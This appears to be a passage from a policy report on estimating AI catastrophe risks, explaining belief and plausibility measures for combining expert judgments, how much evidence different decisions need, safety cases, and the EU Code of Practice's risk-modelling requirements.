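Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. They might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the belief. Two sides definitely have no star, which leaves 4/6 as the plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents the three unseen sides. If all six sides were visible, belief, plausibility and probability would be equal.

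For an AI risk, each expert divides 100% among evidence that the event will happen, evidence that it will not, and ignorance. Suppose two experts with independent evidence consider whether criminals will use a new AI model to shut down a regional grid next year. A specialist in criminal hackers gives 20% to yes, 10% to no and 70% to "don't know". A grid engineer gives 10%, 60% and 30%. The analyst multiplies each of the specialist's numbers by each of the engineer's:

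| | Engineer: yes (0.1) | Engineer: no (0.6) | Engineer: don't know (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist: yes (0.2) | 0.02 yes | 0.12 conflict | 0.06 yes |
| Specialist: no (0.1) | 0.01 conflict | 0.06 no | 0.03 no |
| Specialist: don't know (0.7) | 0.07 yes | 0.42 no | 0.21 don't know |

If one expert has evidence and the other does not know, the evidence counts toward yes or no. The totals are 0.15 for yes, 0.51 for no, 0.21 for "don't know" and 0.13 for conflict, where one expert's evidence supports yes and the other's supports no.

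The analyst then has to decide what to do with the conflict. Under Yager's rule, she adds it to ignorance, so the belief is 15% and the plausibility is 49% (0.15 + 0.21 + 0.13). Under Dempster's rule, she discards it and divides the other totals by 0.87 so they add up to 1. This gives a belief of 17% and a plausibility of 41%.

The combined evidence lets the official see how much is unknown. Lohn would convert it to a probability by dividing the support for yes by the support for yes and no together, which gives 0.15/0.66, or 23%. An official who hears only "23%" cannot tell that about a third of the total is ignorance or conflict. Lohn gives a more extreme example in which two experts' evidence converts to the same probability, 25%. One expert has complete evidence, 25% of it for catastrophe and 75% against. The other assigns 0.1% for and 0.3% against and knows almost nothing, so more research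 could change that expert's answer completely.

The official loses a straightforward way to decide. Suppose the blackout would cost $100 million. If she treats 15% and 49% as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, her expected loss is between $15 million and $49 million. A safeguard that prevents the blackout is worth buying at $10 million but not at $60 million. At $30 million, she needs a further rule, such as always using the higher figure. Lohn himself warns that belief and plausibility are not always valid bounds on a probability, particularly when the evidence conflicts.

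The results also depend heavily on how the analyst interprets the experts. Lohn imagines two who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. The 32% is higher than either expert's figure because both rules treat the experts' evidence as independent. If the experts have read the same articles, the analyst has counted the same evidence twice. Lohn recommends a different method for that case, one that works more like an average.

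There is also no obvious way to score such answers. An expert who always gives a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100% can never be wrong, much like one whose intervals cover every possible value. Cooke has challenged supporters of imprecise probabilities to define a good assessment and to measure how well their methods perform. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, and says he mainly wants to help people think and communicate about risk. Until someone finds a way to score belief and plausibility, they do not meet the requirement of empirical control.

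Lohn's practical advice avoids most of these problems. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for the event is and how strong the evidence against it is. Any panel can add those two questions, and the answers are useful even if nobody combines them with a formula.

### How much evidence each use needs

An estimate may be good enough for some decisions but not others. Ranking safeguards against the same attack is the least demanding use, because many errors cancel out. Suppose a panel thinks that 60% of attackers pass a certain step, and that better filtering would cut this to 45% and staff training to 55%. If all three figures are a fifth too high, the true values are 50%, 37.5% and about 46%, and filtering is still the better choice. But the order could be wrong if the experts understand filtering much less well than training.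 The auditor should therefore check that the experts all had the same safeguards in mind, and see whether most of them rank the two in the same order. Seed questions help, but a ranking can be useful without them.

People whose estimates of the probability of extinction differ a hundredfold could still agree on how to rank measures for reducing it. A sceptic at 0.1% and a pessimist at 10% might both think that one measure would halve the risk and that another would reduce it by a tenth. The analyst has to ask about each measure separately to find this out.

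An estimate needs much stronger evidence when it is compared with a release threshold, because its level matters. Suppose a regulator allows the release of an AI model only if the annual probability of a $1 billion attack is below 1%, and a panel estimates 0.8%. If the true figure is a third higher, about 1.07%, the model should not be released. An estimate used this way should pass all six checks and leave a margin for error. If earlier estimates of the same kind were too low by up to a factor of three, the regulator should require a figure below about 0.33%.

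A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that safety cases do not aim to cover every scenario or to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. They want risk models to provide evidence for safety cases and do not want safety cases to replace risk models. Since the developer usually writes the case and wants it to succeed, the main danger is an estimate that is too low. The developer should therefore rely on a high quantile, such as the panel's 95% point, and show that the true answers to the seed questions exceeded such points about as rarely as the panel claimed.

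Safety arguments for AI would also depend more on elicited probabilities than those in other fields do. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers can offer few such guarantees, because they train their models instead of designing each part and do not fully understand how the models work. A safety case for AI may thus have to rely heavily on expert judgment, even though that judgment is least tested in this field.

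### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European regulators already expect AI companies to estimate these risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act, and CSET thought it might shape expectations worldwide. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply by other means, and the Commission's enforcement was to begin on 2 August 2026.

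Companies that sign the Code promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to model each major risk and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The current text names no method that would qualify. Its glossary defines the state of the art only as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what this means for AI risk modelling.

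The Code allows companies to give qualitative estimates instead of probabilities. Its examples include a risk score of "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. Companies must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. This flexibility is sensible when the alternative is an invented number. But one company could write "unlikely" to mean 1% and another could write it to mean 20%, and a regulator could not tell the difference.

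The Code requires companies to record the main decisions in their risk assessments and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and to show these records to the EU's AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore apply all six checks to an elicited estimate. Outsiders will usually see less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Companies may also remove commercially sensitive details from the summaries.

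The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable contain the requirement closest to empirical control. Companies must include a safety margin that allows for the limits of their assessments, and the European Commission gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider. A company can base the margin on how its experts scored on seed questions, but without those scores it will have to guess how large the margin should be.
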